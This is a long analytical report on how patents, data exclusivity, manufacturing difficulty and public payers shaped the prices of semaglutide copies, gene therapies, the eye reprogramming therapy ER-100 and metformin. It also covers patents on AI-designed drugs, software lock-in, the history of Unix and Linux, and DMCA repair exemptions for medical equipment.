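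Semaglutide sales have grown quickly, from 114,000 units in February to about 434,000 in September, according to figures from the market research company Pharmarack in Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026). Spending rose more slowly, from 48 crore rupees (480 million) to 113 crore, so the average price per unit fell from about 4,200 rupees to 2,600. Copies made up 74 percent of September's units. That leaves about 113,000 for Novo Nordisk, almost exactly its sales in February, when it had no competitors. Some of its customers must have switched to copies while new ones replaced them, but overall the copies seem to have mostly reached additional patients.

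Sales growth slowed from 88 percent in April to 12 percent in May and 4 percent in June, and sales were flat in August. By June, unsold stock was building up at distributors, according to Business Today's *Waistlines expand but drug stocks pile up* (2026). Doctors told Business Standard that fewer people were asking for the drug for cosmetic reasons, such as losing weight before a wedding, which accounts for some of the slowdown.

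Price is probably still a large part of it. Natco's cheapest injection costs 15,480 rupees a year, nearly 8 percent of India's average income of roughly 200,000 rupees a head. Flynn and colleagues assumed people would spend 5 percent, and most Indians earn less than the average. Sharma notes that most private health policies exclude treatment for obesity. If each unit lasts about a month, September's sales would be enough to treat 434,000 people, or about one for every 300 of the 135 million Indians with diabetes, without counting those who take it to lose weight. Eli Lilly's patented Mounjaro was still the top seller by value among drugs of this type in the year to August, according to Free Press Journal's *Mounjaro Becomes India’s Top-Selling GLP-1 Drug*.

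Doctors limit access too. In a 2024 survey that Sharma cites, fewer than a third of general practitioners outside the largest Indian cities felt confident starting a patient on this kind of drug without a specialist's help. The regulator has also received complaints about people injecting themselves without medical advice.

The one serious quality problem has been at Dr. Reddy's, one of the largest makers of copies, which found in July 2026 that some batches did not meet specification because of a fault with the active ingredient. It stopped supplying the drug. Torrent, which sold pens made by Dr. Reddy's, recalled some of them but said patients were not at risk, according to IANS's *Torrent Pharma recalls select Semalix injection batches* (2026). Torrent kept selling pens from two other manufacturers. The fault appeared after Dr. Reddy's had expanded its production of the ingredient, according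 to EconoTimes' *Dr. Reddy’s Targets Conditional November Semaglutide Supply Restart* (2026). Supplies resumed on 30 November, nearly five months later, according to Reuters' *India’s Dr Reddy’s resumes commercial supplies of semaglutide* (2026).

Novo Nordisk argues that its long experience and its own manufacturing process set its product apart from the copies. The company has an interest in saying so, and one maker's faulty batches do not prove that copies in general are worse. But the episode suggests that semaglutide, a long chain of amino acids, is harder to make in quantity than an HIV pill. Having many manufacturers limited the damage, and sales of injectable semaglutide rose by 11 percent in September while Dr. Reddy's was still out of the market.

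### Semaglutide in Brazil, Canada, China and the United States

Brazil's patent also ended in March 2026, but its regulator, Anvisa, had approved no copies by then. It approved five new injections in late July, according to El Imparcial's *Brasil ahora cuenta con cinco nuevos medicamentos inyectables para la diabetes* (2026). In August it approved the first product legally classed as a generic, made by the Brazilian company EMS, but a government committee still had to set the maximum price, as Jornal de Brasília's *Anvisa aprova primeiro genérico de semaglutida do país* (2026) reports. By September there were ten new pens. An executive at a Brazilian manufacturer told Elias (2026), in *Fazer uma caneta é caro e o preço não deve desabar mais*, that pens are expensive to make and that prices should not collapse further. Sellers have an interest in saying this, but the gap between the prices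 of Natco's basic injection and its pen also suggests that pens are expensive to make.

Novo Nordisk lost its Canadian patent on semaglutide years early because it had stopped paying a renewal fee of a few hundred dollars. Generic versions still had to wait until data exclusivity ended in January 2026. Health Canada had approved three by the end of June, and the third, from Apotex, was the first for weight loss, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada approves first generic semaglutide injection for weight loss* (2026). Reuters' *Aspen Pharmacare wins Canada approval for generic Ozempic after Novo patent expiry* (2026) reports that the South African company Aspen won approval for another in July, for diabetes. The number of makers matters because Canada's public drug plans generally pay about half the brand's price for a generic when there are two makers and about a third or less when there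 are three.

In China the patent expired on the same day as in India. At least 11 candidates from Chinese companies had already reached the final stage of trials in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). *Regulatory Hold For China's Most Advanced Domestic Semaglutide Biosimilar Over 'Data Protection'* (Yan, 2026) reports that at the end of March the regulator was holding up the most advanced one, from Jiuyuan Gene, over data protection. Other companies expected a delay of about another year, according to iTiger's *Domestic Semaglutide's First Approval Faces Delays as Companies Cite Data Exclusivity Period*. The delay fits the law, since China protects trial data for six years and approved Ozempic in 2021. Jiuyuan had run its own trial in 370 people, but only to show that its product matched an existing drug, so its application still relied on the earlier research.

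China has no cheap copy of semaglutide, but its state insurance scheme has covered the branded version, Ozempic, for patients with diabetes since 2022. It also covers rival drugs from Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innogen. AsiaOne's *Pfizer, Innovent GLP-1 drugs added to China national insurance for diabetes* (2026) reports that two more, from Pfizer and Innovent, will be added in January 2027, and that companies often accept lower prices to be listed.

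Ozempic's patent in the United States runs until 2032, according to Fortune, and its list price was close to $1,000 a month in 2025. That November, after months of pressure from the White House, Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly agreed to sell their drugs to Medicare, the public insurance for older people, for $245 a month. American patients may get a lower price long before a copy arrives, but $245 is still more than 17 times the cheapest price in India.

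### Gene therapies

A gene therapy gives a patient's cells a working copy of a gene or edits their existing genes, usually in a single treatment. Novartis's Zolgensma, for a muscle-wasting disease that kills infants, cost $2.1 million when it reached the American market in 2019. Hemgenix, for a form of haemophilia, cost $3.5 million at its launch in 2022, and Lenmeldy, for a fatal brain disease of children, cost $4.25 million at its launch in 2024. The disease Lenmeldy treats affects fewer than 40 American babies a year, so the drug's owner must recover the cost of research, testing and a specialised factory from very few sales.

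Production is also expensive. Zolgensma uses a harmless virus to carry the gene. The manufacturer grows human cells in tanks, uses them to produce the virus, separates the useful particles from the empty ones, and tests every batch. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, starts with the patient's own blood stem cells. Technicians edit the cells and send them back, so each patient needs a separate batch. The patient also needs chemotherapy and weeks in hospital before the edited cells start making blood cells.

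Companies disclose little about what gene therapies cost to make. Rough published estimates for a virus-based treatment often fall between $500,000 and $1 million a dose. If the lower figure is right for Zolgensma, removing the patent and all profit would cut its price by about three-quarters, but almost no family could afford the remaining $500,000.

Manufacturing cost does not fully explain these prices, though. Luxturna, a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, costs $850,000 for both eyes. It uses less than a thousandth as much virus as Zolgensma does for a five-kilogram baby, yet costs two-fifths as much. The number of patients and the owner's freedom to set the price must account for much of Luxturna's price. An ageing treatment for one small organ might still be far cheaper to make than one for the whole body, because it would need less virus. At the same dose per kilogram,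 a 70-kilogram adult would need 14 times as much virus as the baby.

The expiry of the patents may not change much soon, because the original maker can keep its know-how secret. Odeh points out that biological medicines are hard, though not impossible, to reproduce without it. A company copying Zolgensma would have to develop its own process and then persuade a regulator that its product was close enough to the original. Nobody had done this for any gene therapy by the end of 2025.

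Some companies have abandoned gene therapies while they still had a monopoly on them. Glybera, the first gene therapy approved in Europe, went on sale for about €1 million and had one paying patient before its owner let the approval lapse in 2017. Bluebird bio withdrew two therapies from Europe in 2021 after failing to agree prices with governments. The Italian charity Fondazione Telethon took over Strimvelis, a treatment for children born without a working immune system, when its owner no longer wanted it. Competition would not have helped these patients, because no company expected to profit from treating them.

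Where people get these treatments, a public insurer usually pays. England's health service agreed a confidential discount on Zolgensma in 2021, less than two years after the American launch, and offered the drug to all eligible babies. In countries where Zolgensma was not approved, Novartis gave away up to 100 doses a year and chose the children by lottery. From January 2027, China's state insurance will cover its first CAR-T therapy, which engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, AsiaOne reports. Most people with sickle cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could give Casgevy even if it were free.

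### What decided the speed

The easier a treatment was for other companies to copy, the further its price could fall. HIV drugs and sofosbuvir are small molecules that a competent chemist can reproduce, and copies eventually sold for around one percent of the original price. Semaglutide is harder to make, and the first Indian copies cost between about an eighth and three-quarters of the original's lowest price. Gene therapies have no copies. A pill that slowed ageing would probably follow the pattern of HIV drugs and sofosbuvir, while a partial reprogramming therapy carried by a virus would start out much closer to that of gene therapies.

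How many people benefited from lower prices depended on whether the government paid for treatment. Egypt bought hepatitis C drugs for everyone and actively looked for patients, and it did better than the much richer United States. South Africa had access to cheap HIV drugs for about three years before its government began to provide them. India has cheap semaglutide but almost no insurance for it, and sales levelled off within months. Paying for an ageing treatment would be unusually expensive because every adult might qualify, so a government might well start with the oldest or the sickest.

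Political pressure worked best when campaigners could point to a cheaper product. Drug companies had been suing South Africa for three years when Cipla's offer made their prices very hard to defend, and they dropped the case within about ten weeks. American pressure lowered the price of semaglutide without a legal copy, but the US government was also a huge customer. How much pressure an ageing treatment would attract is hard to predict. Everyone would have a stake in it, but people who die of old age are not an obvious group of victims the way people with AIDS were.

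For semaglutide, the expiry date mattered most, but patent expiry alone did not determine when copies arrived. The Indian, Brazilian and Chinese patents all ended in March 2026. Copies arrived the next day in India and some months later in Brazil, and in China they were expected to take about another year. A ministry planning for an anti-ageing drug therefore needs to know when the patent and data exclusivity end in its own country, and when its regulator could finish reviewing a copy. It can bring the end of that review forward, as India did, by accepting applications before the patent expires.

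## Finding out who holds the rights to a life-extension treatment

Copies of a treatment can go on sale only when every right that blocks them has ended, so a ministry has to find out who holds each right and when it ends. This is fairly easy for pills sold in the United States, because the drug regulator publishes the patents that each maker has reported. For biologics it publishes patents only after a rival has applied to sell a copy, and for treatments still in trials it publishes none. Without a published list, the ministry has to piece the answer together from patent databases, trial registries and company announcements. ER-100, the first partial reprogramming therapy tried in a person, is a good case to practise on.

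### What ER-100 does

ER-100 is an injection into the eye from Life Biosciences, a company in Boston. An ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, gave the first one in April 2026, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). The patient was a man in his early seventies who had glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and could see only about half of what was in front of him.

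The injection carries three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes make OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, proteins that switch other genes on and off. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that these three and a fourth, c-Myc, can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. This would be dangerous in a patient, because a nerve cell that loses its identity stops working and may form a tumour. David Sinclair, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, and Yuancheng Lu, then his student, left out c-Myc and tried to stop the process partway.

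The margin for error may be small outside the eye. In their American patent, *Cellular reprogramming to reverse aging and promote organ and tissue regeneration*, Sinclair and Lu (2025) report that mice engineered to make the three proteins throughout their bodies died two days after the genes came on. Mice that received the genes by virus had no tumours or weight loss in three months. The eye is enclosed, and Sinclair told National Geographic that the FDA "loves enclosed spaces for safety reasons".

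Life Biosciences uses an antibiotic to control when the three genes are active. In the version it has patented, one harmless virus carries the genes and a second carries a switch that works only in the presence of a drug such as doxycycline, which is old and cheap. Patients in the trial take doxycycline for 56 days, and the genes should turn off when they stop.

### Which patents cover it, and until when

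Harvard owns the patent on Sinclair and Lu's method. The American patent office granted it on 16 September 2025, from an application Harvard made in February 2024. That application was a continuation, meaning a new set of claims based on an earlier application, so the patent's 20 years run from the earlier filing date. Harvard filed the earlier international application on 27 September 2019. The patent should therefore end in September 2039, unless the patent office has added time for its own delays or a later extension makes up for time spent on testing.

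A searcher also has to read the claims, the numbered sentences at the end that define what the owner can stop others doing. The description before them is much broader. In it, Sinclair and Lu discuss reversing ageing in whole animals, activating the three genes with drugs and antibodies, and even changing the taste of meat. The first claim covers putting the three genes, without c-Myc, into nerve cells that remain nerve cells. ER-100 does that. Life Biosciences has tested the approach on liver disease in mice, but it would need another patent from the same family, or a new one, to cover a liver treatment.

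A rival who used different genes, or a drug instead of genes, would probably not infringe the claim. Researchers at Calico, Google's ageing-research company, reported in 2022 that several combinations of reprogramming genes restored youthful gene activity in cells.

Life Biosciences has its own, narrower patent, *Methods of treating non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* (Wathier, Cermak and Mannick, 2025). It covers using the two viruses and the antibiotic to treat this condition, known as NAION, a sudden loss of vision that occurs when too little blood reaches the optic nerve. The company applied in May 2023, so the 20 years end in May 2043. The claims do not include glaucoma, so a rival might be able to sell a copy for glaucoma after 2039, while the NAION patent was still in force, provided that it did not market the copy for NAION.

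US data exclusivity may matter more than either patent. It would last 12 years from approval, so if the treatment is approved after May 2031, copies would stay off the market past May 2043.

| Right in the United States | Holder | What it blocks | Expected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method patent | Harvard, under licence to a Life Biosciences subsidiary | Putting the three genes into nerve cells | September 2039 |
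| NAION patent | Life Biosciences | Treating NAION with the two-virus version | May 2043 |
| Data exclusivity | Life Biosciences, if it wins approval | Approval of copies that rely on its trials | 12 years after approval |
| Trade secrets | Life Biosciences and any manufacturer it hires | Use of its production know-how | No fixed date |

Other people's patents may also matter. Sinclair and Lu cite many earlier patents, including several on the antibiotic switch. A citation does not mean that a copier needs a licence, and the oldest of these patents expired years ago, but the US patent office reissued one in 2023. Yamanaka's basic patents are based on applications filed from 2006 onwards and are reaching the end of their 20-year terms.

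The American dates apply only in the United States. An international application only preserves the right to apply for a patent in each member country, usually until 30 months after the first filing. Harvard first filed on 28 September 2018, and its application entered the American system on 26 March 2021, two days before the 30 months were up. In most countries where Harvard had not applied by about then, it can no longer get this patent, and a local company would be free to use the method. WIPO's free Patentscope database shows many of these national applications, though a ministry should confirm the result with its own patent office.

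### Who can give permission

Harvard owns the first patent but does not sell medicines. Life Biosciences (2021) said that its subsidiary Iduna Therapeutics held the licence from Harvard. Sinclair, the inventor, co-founded Life Biosciences, so he has a stake in the company that licensed his university's invention. Such arrangements are common in biotechnology.

The statement did not give the terms of the licence. A health ministry would want to know whether it is exclusive, which diseases and countries it covers, and whether Harvard kept the right to license others if the company neglects poorer countries. In 2009 Harvard and other universities promised to seek licence terms that would make their medicines available in developing countries. The US government also has certain rights in the invention because Sinclair and Lu had grants from the National Institutes of Health.

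A government that wanted to license a local manufacturer might therefore have to deal with the university, the company and perhaps its subsidiary, and it would still lack the know-how. The law firm Foley & Lardner argues that lasting commercial value in this field will often come from delivery, control of the genes and manufacturing, because the three genes alone are not a usable product. Law firms that advise biotechnology companies have a reason to encourage more patenting, but the record of gene therapies supports the point about manufacturing.

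### What the trial can show

MediFind's *Glaucoma Clinical Trials*, which copies the official registry entry, gives the trial's target as 18 people aged 40 to 85. Twelve will have glaucoma, and three to six will have had NAION within the previous two weeks. Each receives one injection in one eye. The glaucoma patients get either 200 billion or 600 billion virus particles, and the investigators can use the results to choose the dose for NAION. They will follow patients for up to five years and expect to finish in March 2032.

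The trial's main purpose is to look for harm, but a trial of 12 people can reveal only common harms. If none of the 12 glaucoma patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 22 percent. Cancer, the best-known danger of reprogramming, might take longer than five years to appear.

Life Biosciences reported its first results in October 2026, at a meeting of American eye doctors. Its *Pipeline* describes three glaucoma patients 56 days after an injection of the lower dose. None had a serious side effect. In two, at least 28 percent of the points in a standard visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels, the unit for the faintest light a person can detect. The safety board then let the trial move to the higher dose.

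Park (2026) is right to say "may" in the title *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, because the trial has no untreated group and both the patients and the doctors know who got the drug. People often do better on visual field tests with practice, and scores in badly damaged parts of the eye vary a good deal between visits. The results are about eyesight, and the company has measured the age of cells only in animals. Even a clear success would show only that ER-100 helps damaged optic nerves. Testing whether the same genes could slow ageing elsewhere in the body would require separate trials, with a much greater risk of harm.

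Treating a 70-kilogram adult's whole body at Zolgensma's dose per kilogram would take nearly 13,000 times as much virus as the higher dose of ER-100, so a treatment for ageing might be expensive even if the eye treatment is cheap.

The eye version could still be expensive if a company launched ER-100 for NAION first. Wathier and colleagues estimate about 6,000 new cases of NAION a year, while glaucoma affects millions of Americans. With few patients from whom to recover its costs, the company might set a high price. Lowering the price later for glaucoma patients would mean lowering it for everyone, because both groups would use the same product.

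### Who owns the other companies

Life Biosciences is one of the smaller companies in the field, although it raised $80 million in April 2026 (Sami, 2026, *With $80M series D, Life Biosciences advances epigenetic reprogramming*). National Geographic names four other companies, all with very rich backers.

| Company | Known backing | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Altos Labs | $3 billion from investors at its launch in 2022, reportedly including Jeff Bezos of Amazon | Reprogramming cells |
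| Calico | Set up by Google in 2013 and now part of its parent, Alphabet | The biology of ageing and related diseases |
| NewLimit | Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase | Reprogramming, for diseases first |
| Retro Biosciences | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Reprogramming, and clearing waste from cells |
| Life Biosciences | Private investors, with Sinclair as a co-founder | Reprogramming, starting with the eye |

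A company's famous backer does not necessarily control its patents. An investor's power over a treatment depends on how many votes their shares carry and on the company's agreements with universities and partners. Altos, NewLimit, Retro and Life Biosciences are private companies and do not have to publish most of this information. Calico's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but Calico is such a small part of it that Alphabet's accounts contain little information about Calico's licences.

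The rights to a treatment can also change hands. A small company called AveXis developed Zolgensma from research at a children's hospital in Ohio. Novartis bought AveXis for $8.7 billion in 2018, a year before the treatment went on sale. A company as small as Life Biosciences would probably need a partner or a buyer to pay for large trials, so whoever owns ER-100 now may not set its price. A ministry should repeat the search whenever a treatment enters a new stage of trials.

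Five companies with different sets of reprogramming genes could push one another's prices down, as Gilead and AbbVie did with hepatitis C cures, unless one of them bought the others or held a patent they all needed.

### What a company can patent

A patent on a new molecule gives the strongest protection because it covers every use of the molecule, including undiscovered ones. A drug company that made a new pill to slow ageing would patent the pill itself. Under the Myriad ruling, nobody can patent natural genes such as OCT4 as such in the United States, but an engineered virus that carries them can qualify.

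Many countries also allow patents on new uses for old drugs, but these patents are hard to enforce. Suppose a company proved that an old blood-pressure pill slows ageing and patented that use. Doctors could still prescribe the cheap version, pharmacists would dispense it without knowing what it was for, and the company would have to prove infringement. New delivery methods, such as a slow-release injection, are easier to protect, though the old form remains available.

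Like some other patent laws, the European Patent Convention bars patents on methods of treatment by surgery or therapy, so that a patent cannot stop a doctor from treating a patient. The European Patent Office would refuse Harvard's American claim if it described a method of treatment. But the convention allows patents on a product for use in a treatment, so Harvard's lawyers could claim a virus carrying the three genes "for use in treating glaucoma". Harvard could enforce that patent against a rival manufacturer, but not against a doctor treating a patient.

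Europe's exclusion of therapeutic methods from patents has more effect on treatments that need no new product. Some researchers have proposed slowing ageing by replacing part of an older person's blood plasma, which hospitals can do with existing machines. If that worked, a European hospital could offer it without a patent licence. But Europe does not count purely cosmetic methods as therapy, so a company could patent a way of making skin look younger.

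American patent law allows patents on treatment methods. It protects doctors from some lawsuits over using them, but not when the method infringes a biotechnology patent. That exception would cover most gene therapies.

### Why long trials use up patents

Testing uses up patent time. More than six and a half years of Harvard's 20-year patent had passed when the first patient received ER-100. If regulators approved the treatment in 2033, about six years would be left, not counting any extension.

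In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams tested whether losing patent time to long clinical trials affects which drugs companies develop. They begin with two prostate cancer trials. The first tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread, and took three years because most of the patients died quickly. The second tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, and took 18 years. A company that filed a patent at the start of each trial would have had 17 years of protection left to sell the first treatment and two to sell the second, even though the second might have saved more years of life.

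Budish and colleagues studied cancer because patients' survival times differ so widely. They grouped patients by the organ affected and how far the cancer had spread. For each group, they compared the five-year survival rate, a rough guide to how long a trial would take, with the number of trials in an American registry between 1973 and 2011. A group whose survival rate was ten percentage points higher had about 9 percent fewer trials.

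Alternatively, companies may have had fewer good ideas for early cancers, or patients with years to live may have been less willing to try an unproven drug. Budish and colleagues checked this using blood cancers, where regulators have long accepted a surrogate endpoint, meaning an early sign such as a normal blood count, instead of waiting to see who dies. In those cancers, long survival discouraged trials much less. It also discouraged company-funded trials more than publicly funded ones, as expected if patents are part of the reason.

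Budish and colleagues also looked at drugs to prevent cancer, which take even longer to test. American regulators had approved six, all on the basis of surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the shortage of long trials. That figure depends on strong assumptions about what the missing research would have found, so it is better evidence that the problem is large than of its exact size.

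Besides patents, another possible cause is that investors dislike waiting. If so, starting the patent term at approval would help less than a good surrogate endpoint, which shortens the wait.

A trial to show that a pill taken from the age of 50 lengthens life might take 25 years, longer than the patent would last. Companies therefore have good reason to start, as Life Biosciences has, with a disease for which a trial can show results within months. Some researchers hope that regulators will accept a blood test of biological age as a surrogate endpoint for longer life. Such tests exist, but nobody has shown that a drug that improves the score also makes people live longer. If regulators accept one too early, companies could sell useless treatments at monopoly prices.

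### Metformin, the cheap drug that nobody owns

Metformin, by contrast, has long been off patent. Doctors have used it to treat diabetes since the 1950s, and a month's supply costs a few dollars or less. If it slowed ageing, almost every country could afford it immediately.

Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York and colleagues designed a trial called Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) to test whether metformin delays death and diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. They planned to give the drug or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for around six years. The FDA does not approve drugs for ageing as such, but its officials met the researchers in 2015 and were open to the idea of a trial that considered these diseases together.

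Estimates for the TAME trial of metformin ran to tens of millions of dollars, and by the end of 2025 it still lacked full funding and had not enrolled anyone. On most estimates, the $80 million that Life Biosciences raised in one round would have paid for it. No company has much reason to fund the trial, because a successful result would mainly increase sales of other companies' pills. American law offers three years of exclusivity for a new use that needed new trials, but pharmacists could still dispense the old generic.

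The lack of a patent is not the whole explanation, because the evidence for metformin has also weakened. In 2014 a British study led by Craig Bannister found that people with diabetes who took metformin lived slightly longer than similar people without diabetes, but a 2022 Danish study by Matthew Keys and colleagues did not find this advantage. Metformin alone did not significantly lengthen the lives of mice in a large American testing programme, but in a 2024 experiment it slowed several measures of ageing in male monkeys. A cautious funder could reasonably have turned TAME down on scientific grounds, although investors have put billions into reprogramming, for which the evidence in people is thinner still.

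Reliable information on the TAME trial is available from the American Federation for Aging Research, the charity behind it, and from the official trial registry. Some machine-written websites report results from the trial, but it has not produced any. In MILES, a much smaller completed study, 14 older people took metformin for six weeks. Their gene activity changed, but that does not show that they aged more slowly.

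### Drugs that an AI system designs

AI could make it much easier to find new molecules against ageing, which raises the question of who, if anyone, can own them. American patent law requires a human inventor. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected Stephen Thaler's attempt to name his AI system as the inventor on two patent applications, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

Most drug companies want to name a person rather than a machine as the inventor, so they want to know how much that person must do. In 2024 the US patent office told applicants that a human had to contribute significantly to each claim. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. Under the ordinary test of conception, a person must have formed a definite and complete idea of the invention in their own mind. How this test applies is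 unclear when a program proposes a molecule and a chemist merely agrees that it looks promising.

Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to choose the protein it blocks, called TNIK. The disease scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, and its chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients in China, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres after 12 weeks among the 18 who took the highest dose, and fell by 20 among those on a placebo. The groups were small, and the trial was mainly a test of safety.

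Insilico's scientists chose the disease, made the molecules and decided which to keep, so they have a good argument that they are inventors. Scientists at a company that let software do all of this would have a weaker argument. Even if a court struck down that company's patent, copies of its drug could not appear in the United States until its five years of data exclusivity ran out. But a company that expected to lose its patent might not pay for trials at all, which would leave the new molecule in the same position as metformin.

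AI may also help patients by letting rival companies design different molecules that block the same protein without infringing the first patent. It would shorten trials much less than it shortens design. Rentosertib took 18 months to design and years to test, and testing a drug for ageing itself would take longer.

### A checklist for cost

These questions apply to any treatment on its way to approval. The last column gives the answers for ER-100 in late 2026.

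| What to find out | Points to a low price | Points to a high price | ER-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A small molecule in a pill | A virus, or cells made for each patient | A virus, in a very small dose |
| Has anyone patented it in this country? | No application, or a patent near its end | Several patents with years to run | In the United States, until 2039 and 2043 |
| When does data exclusivity end? | Before the patents, or the country has none | Long after the patents | 12 years after any American approval |
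| Who owns the alternatives? | Several competing companies | The same company, or there are none | Other companies, at earlier stages |
| Can others learn to make it? | The method is public | Key steps are secret | Much of the process is probably secret |
| How often do patients need it? | Once, or for a short time | Every year for life | One injection, if the effect lasts |
| How many people could use it? | Millions, who share the fixed costs | A few thousand | Millions for glaucoma, few for NAION |
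| Who paid for the trials? | A government or charity | Investors who expect a return | Investors, after public grants for early research |

A ministry should first ask how expensive the treatment is to make. If it is a pill, it is worth having a lawyer check the patent and exclusivity dates, because they will largely determine when the price falls. If it is expensive to make, the ministry's best course is to support research into better manufacturing.

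## What happened with software: licences, locks and abandoned devices

Unlike gene therapies, which are expensive to manufacture, software costs almost nothing to copy, so an owner could supply a program to everybody for little more than the cost of the downloads. When people go without a program, or lose one they had, the usual cause is a decision by its owner or a government, or the owner's bankruptcy. Software therefore shows fairly clearly how control alone can affect access. It also matters directly to medicine, because pacemakers, insulin pumps and hospital scanners run on it.

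Waiting for rights to expire brought cheap semaglutide to India, but it does not help with software. By the time a program's 95-year copyright ends, few working computers are likely to be able to run it. A software licence can also end long before the copyright does, whereas a patient who buys a pill owns it.

Changing supplier is also harder with software than with drugs. A patient can switch to another maker's generic at the next prescription, but a hospital that changes its records system has to convert its files, retrain its staff and replace any programs that worked only with the old one. Economists call this lock-in, and it lets a supplier raise its price. If a rival program costs $100 a year and switching costs $500 once, the rival would cost $1,500 over ten years, so the present supplier can charge up to $150 a year before the customer gains by leaving. If leaving would require an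 operation or cause death, the supplier can charge almost as much as the customer can pay.

### Unix, GNU and Linux

Unix is an operating system, the program that runs a computer's other programs. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing it in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. A 1956 settlement with the US government kept AT&T out of the computer business, so the company licensed Unix to universities for a small fee and included the source code. Students learned from the code, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, added a great deal to it.

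The cheap licences did not last. In 1979 AT&T barred universities from teaching with the source code of its newest version of Unix. From 1984, after a new settlement broke up its telephone monopoly, AT&T was free to sell software, and it charged far more for the source code. The universities still had their old copies, but the terms had changed for people who had built a decade of work on Unix.

In September 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, announced that he would write GNU, a free replacement for Unix. Copyright law allowed this because he would write all the code from scratch. His General Public License, first published in 1989, used copyright to prevent companies from releasing closed versions of the shared code. Anyone may run, copy, change or sell a program under this licence, but whoever distributes a changed version must supply its source code on the same terms.

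By 1991 GNU had most of an operating system but no working kernel, the core that controls the hardware. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, published a kernel called Linux that year and adopted Stallman's licence for it in 1992. Together, GNU and Linux gave anyone with an ordinary PC a system much like Unix that no owner could withdraw.

Berkeley's programmers had almost finished a free Unix by then. A company called BSDi began selling a version for $995 and advertised it as 99 percent cheaper than AT&T's. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued in 1992. When the parties settled in 1994, Berkeley had to remove three of about 18,000 files. The legal doubt over the other files had lasted almost two years, while Linux gained users. Torvalds said later that he would probably never have written Linux if Berkeley's system had been available when he started.

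In 2003 SCO, which believed it owned Unix, sued IBM for $1 billion, alleging that IBM had put Unix code into Linux. A jury decided in 2010 that Novell owned the Unix copyrights, and IBM settled the last claims against it in 2021. A volunteer project could not have afforded the 18 years of legal fees that IBM paid.

It took about nine years from Stallman's announcement for a complete free system to exist, and about 20 for Linux to displace Unix in its strongest markets, which is no quicker than waiting for a patent to expire. By the end of 2004 Linux ran more than half of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and since 2017 it has run all of them. It also runs most web servers and, as the base of Android, most phones.

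Linux still runs only a few percent of office and home computers. Programmers could move most Unix programs to Linux with small changes, because they had the source code and the two systems worked in much the same way. Windows users had programs in object code that ran only on Windows. Shared code ended the owner's control where users could switch easily, and made much less difference elsewhere.

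Source code also helps only if the machine will run a changed version. TiVo, an American maker of television recorders, built its machines on Linux and published its changes, as the licence required. But each recorder checked its software for TiVo's digital signature and would not run anything without it, so owners could read and rewrite the program but could not use their version on their own recorders.

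### Locks that the law protects

TiVo's check is a digital lock, and American law protects many such locks. Section 1201 of the US copyright act forbids people to bypass a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress added it in 1998, through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), because it was worried about piracy. But the ban applies even when the person has a legal purpose, as Kerwin (2026) points out in *US Copyright Office now accepting petitions for DMCA exemptions*. Since the software inside a tractor or a hospital scanner is a copyrighted work, the ban can stop people from repairing machines they own.

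Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful use during the next three years. The current exemptions, set out in the Federal Register (2024), run until October 2027.

| Who benefits | What they may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a medical device | Get past a lock to read the data their own device produces | They may read the data but not change the device |
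| Owners and repairers of medical equipment | Get past a lock to diagnose, maintain or repair it | They may restore the original function but not improve it |
| Owners of consumer devices | The same | The same, and on game consoles they may repair only the disc drive |
| Security researchers | Test software for flaws in good faith | Laws against hacking still apply |
| Players of abandoned video games | Restore a game whose login server has closed | The game must not need other content from the server |

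The exemption for medical repairs is the least secure. Independent repair companies asked for it during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argued that hospitals otherwise had to buy manufacturers' expensive service contracts or risk a lawsuit, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The Librarian agreed in 2021 and renewed the exemption in 2024, but two manufacturers' trade associations challenged it in court in 2022.

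A federal appeals court ruled against them on 1 September 2026. In the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), the judges accepted that repairers use the software for a new purpose, to restore a broken machine. The repairers keep no copies and sell no rival program, so they do not take sales from the original. But the court decided only that the Librarian had acted reasonably, so a manufacturer could still sue a particular repairer for copying its code.

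Eight weeks later, on 28 October, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except this one (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents had raised enough objections that supporters must now prove their case again, with the first evidence due on 7 December 2026 and the last comments in March 2027. If they fail, hospitals will lose the exemption in October 2027. A hospital about to buy a scanner that it will use for ten years therefore cannot be sure that it may choose who repairs it after that date.

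Even with an exemption, a repairer may find nobody who can lawfully sell the tools to open a lock, because Section 1201 separately bans supplying them. The manufacturer also need not hand over passwords, manuals or parts. NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications, has supported the Librarian's view that some of these problems "may require a broader solution" than the review every three years.

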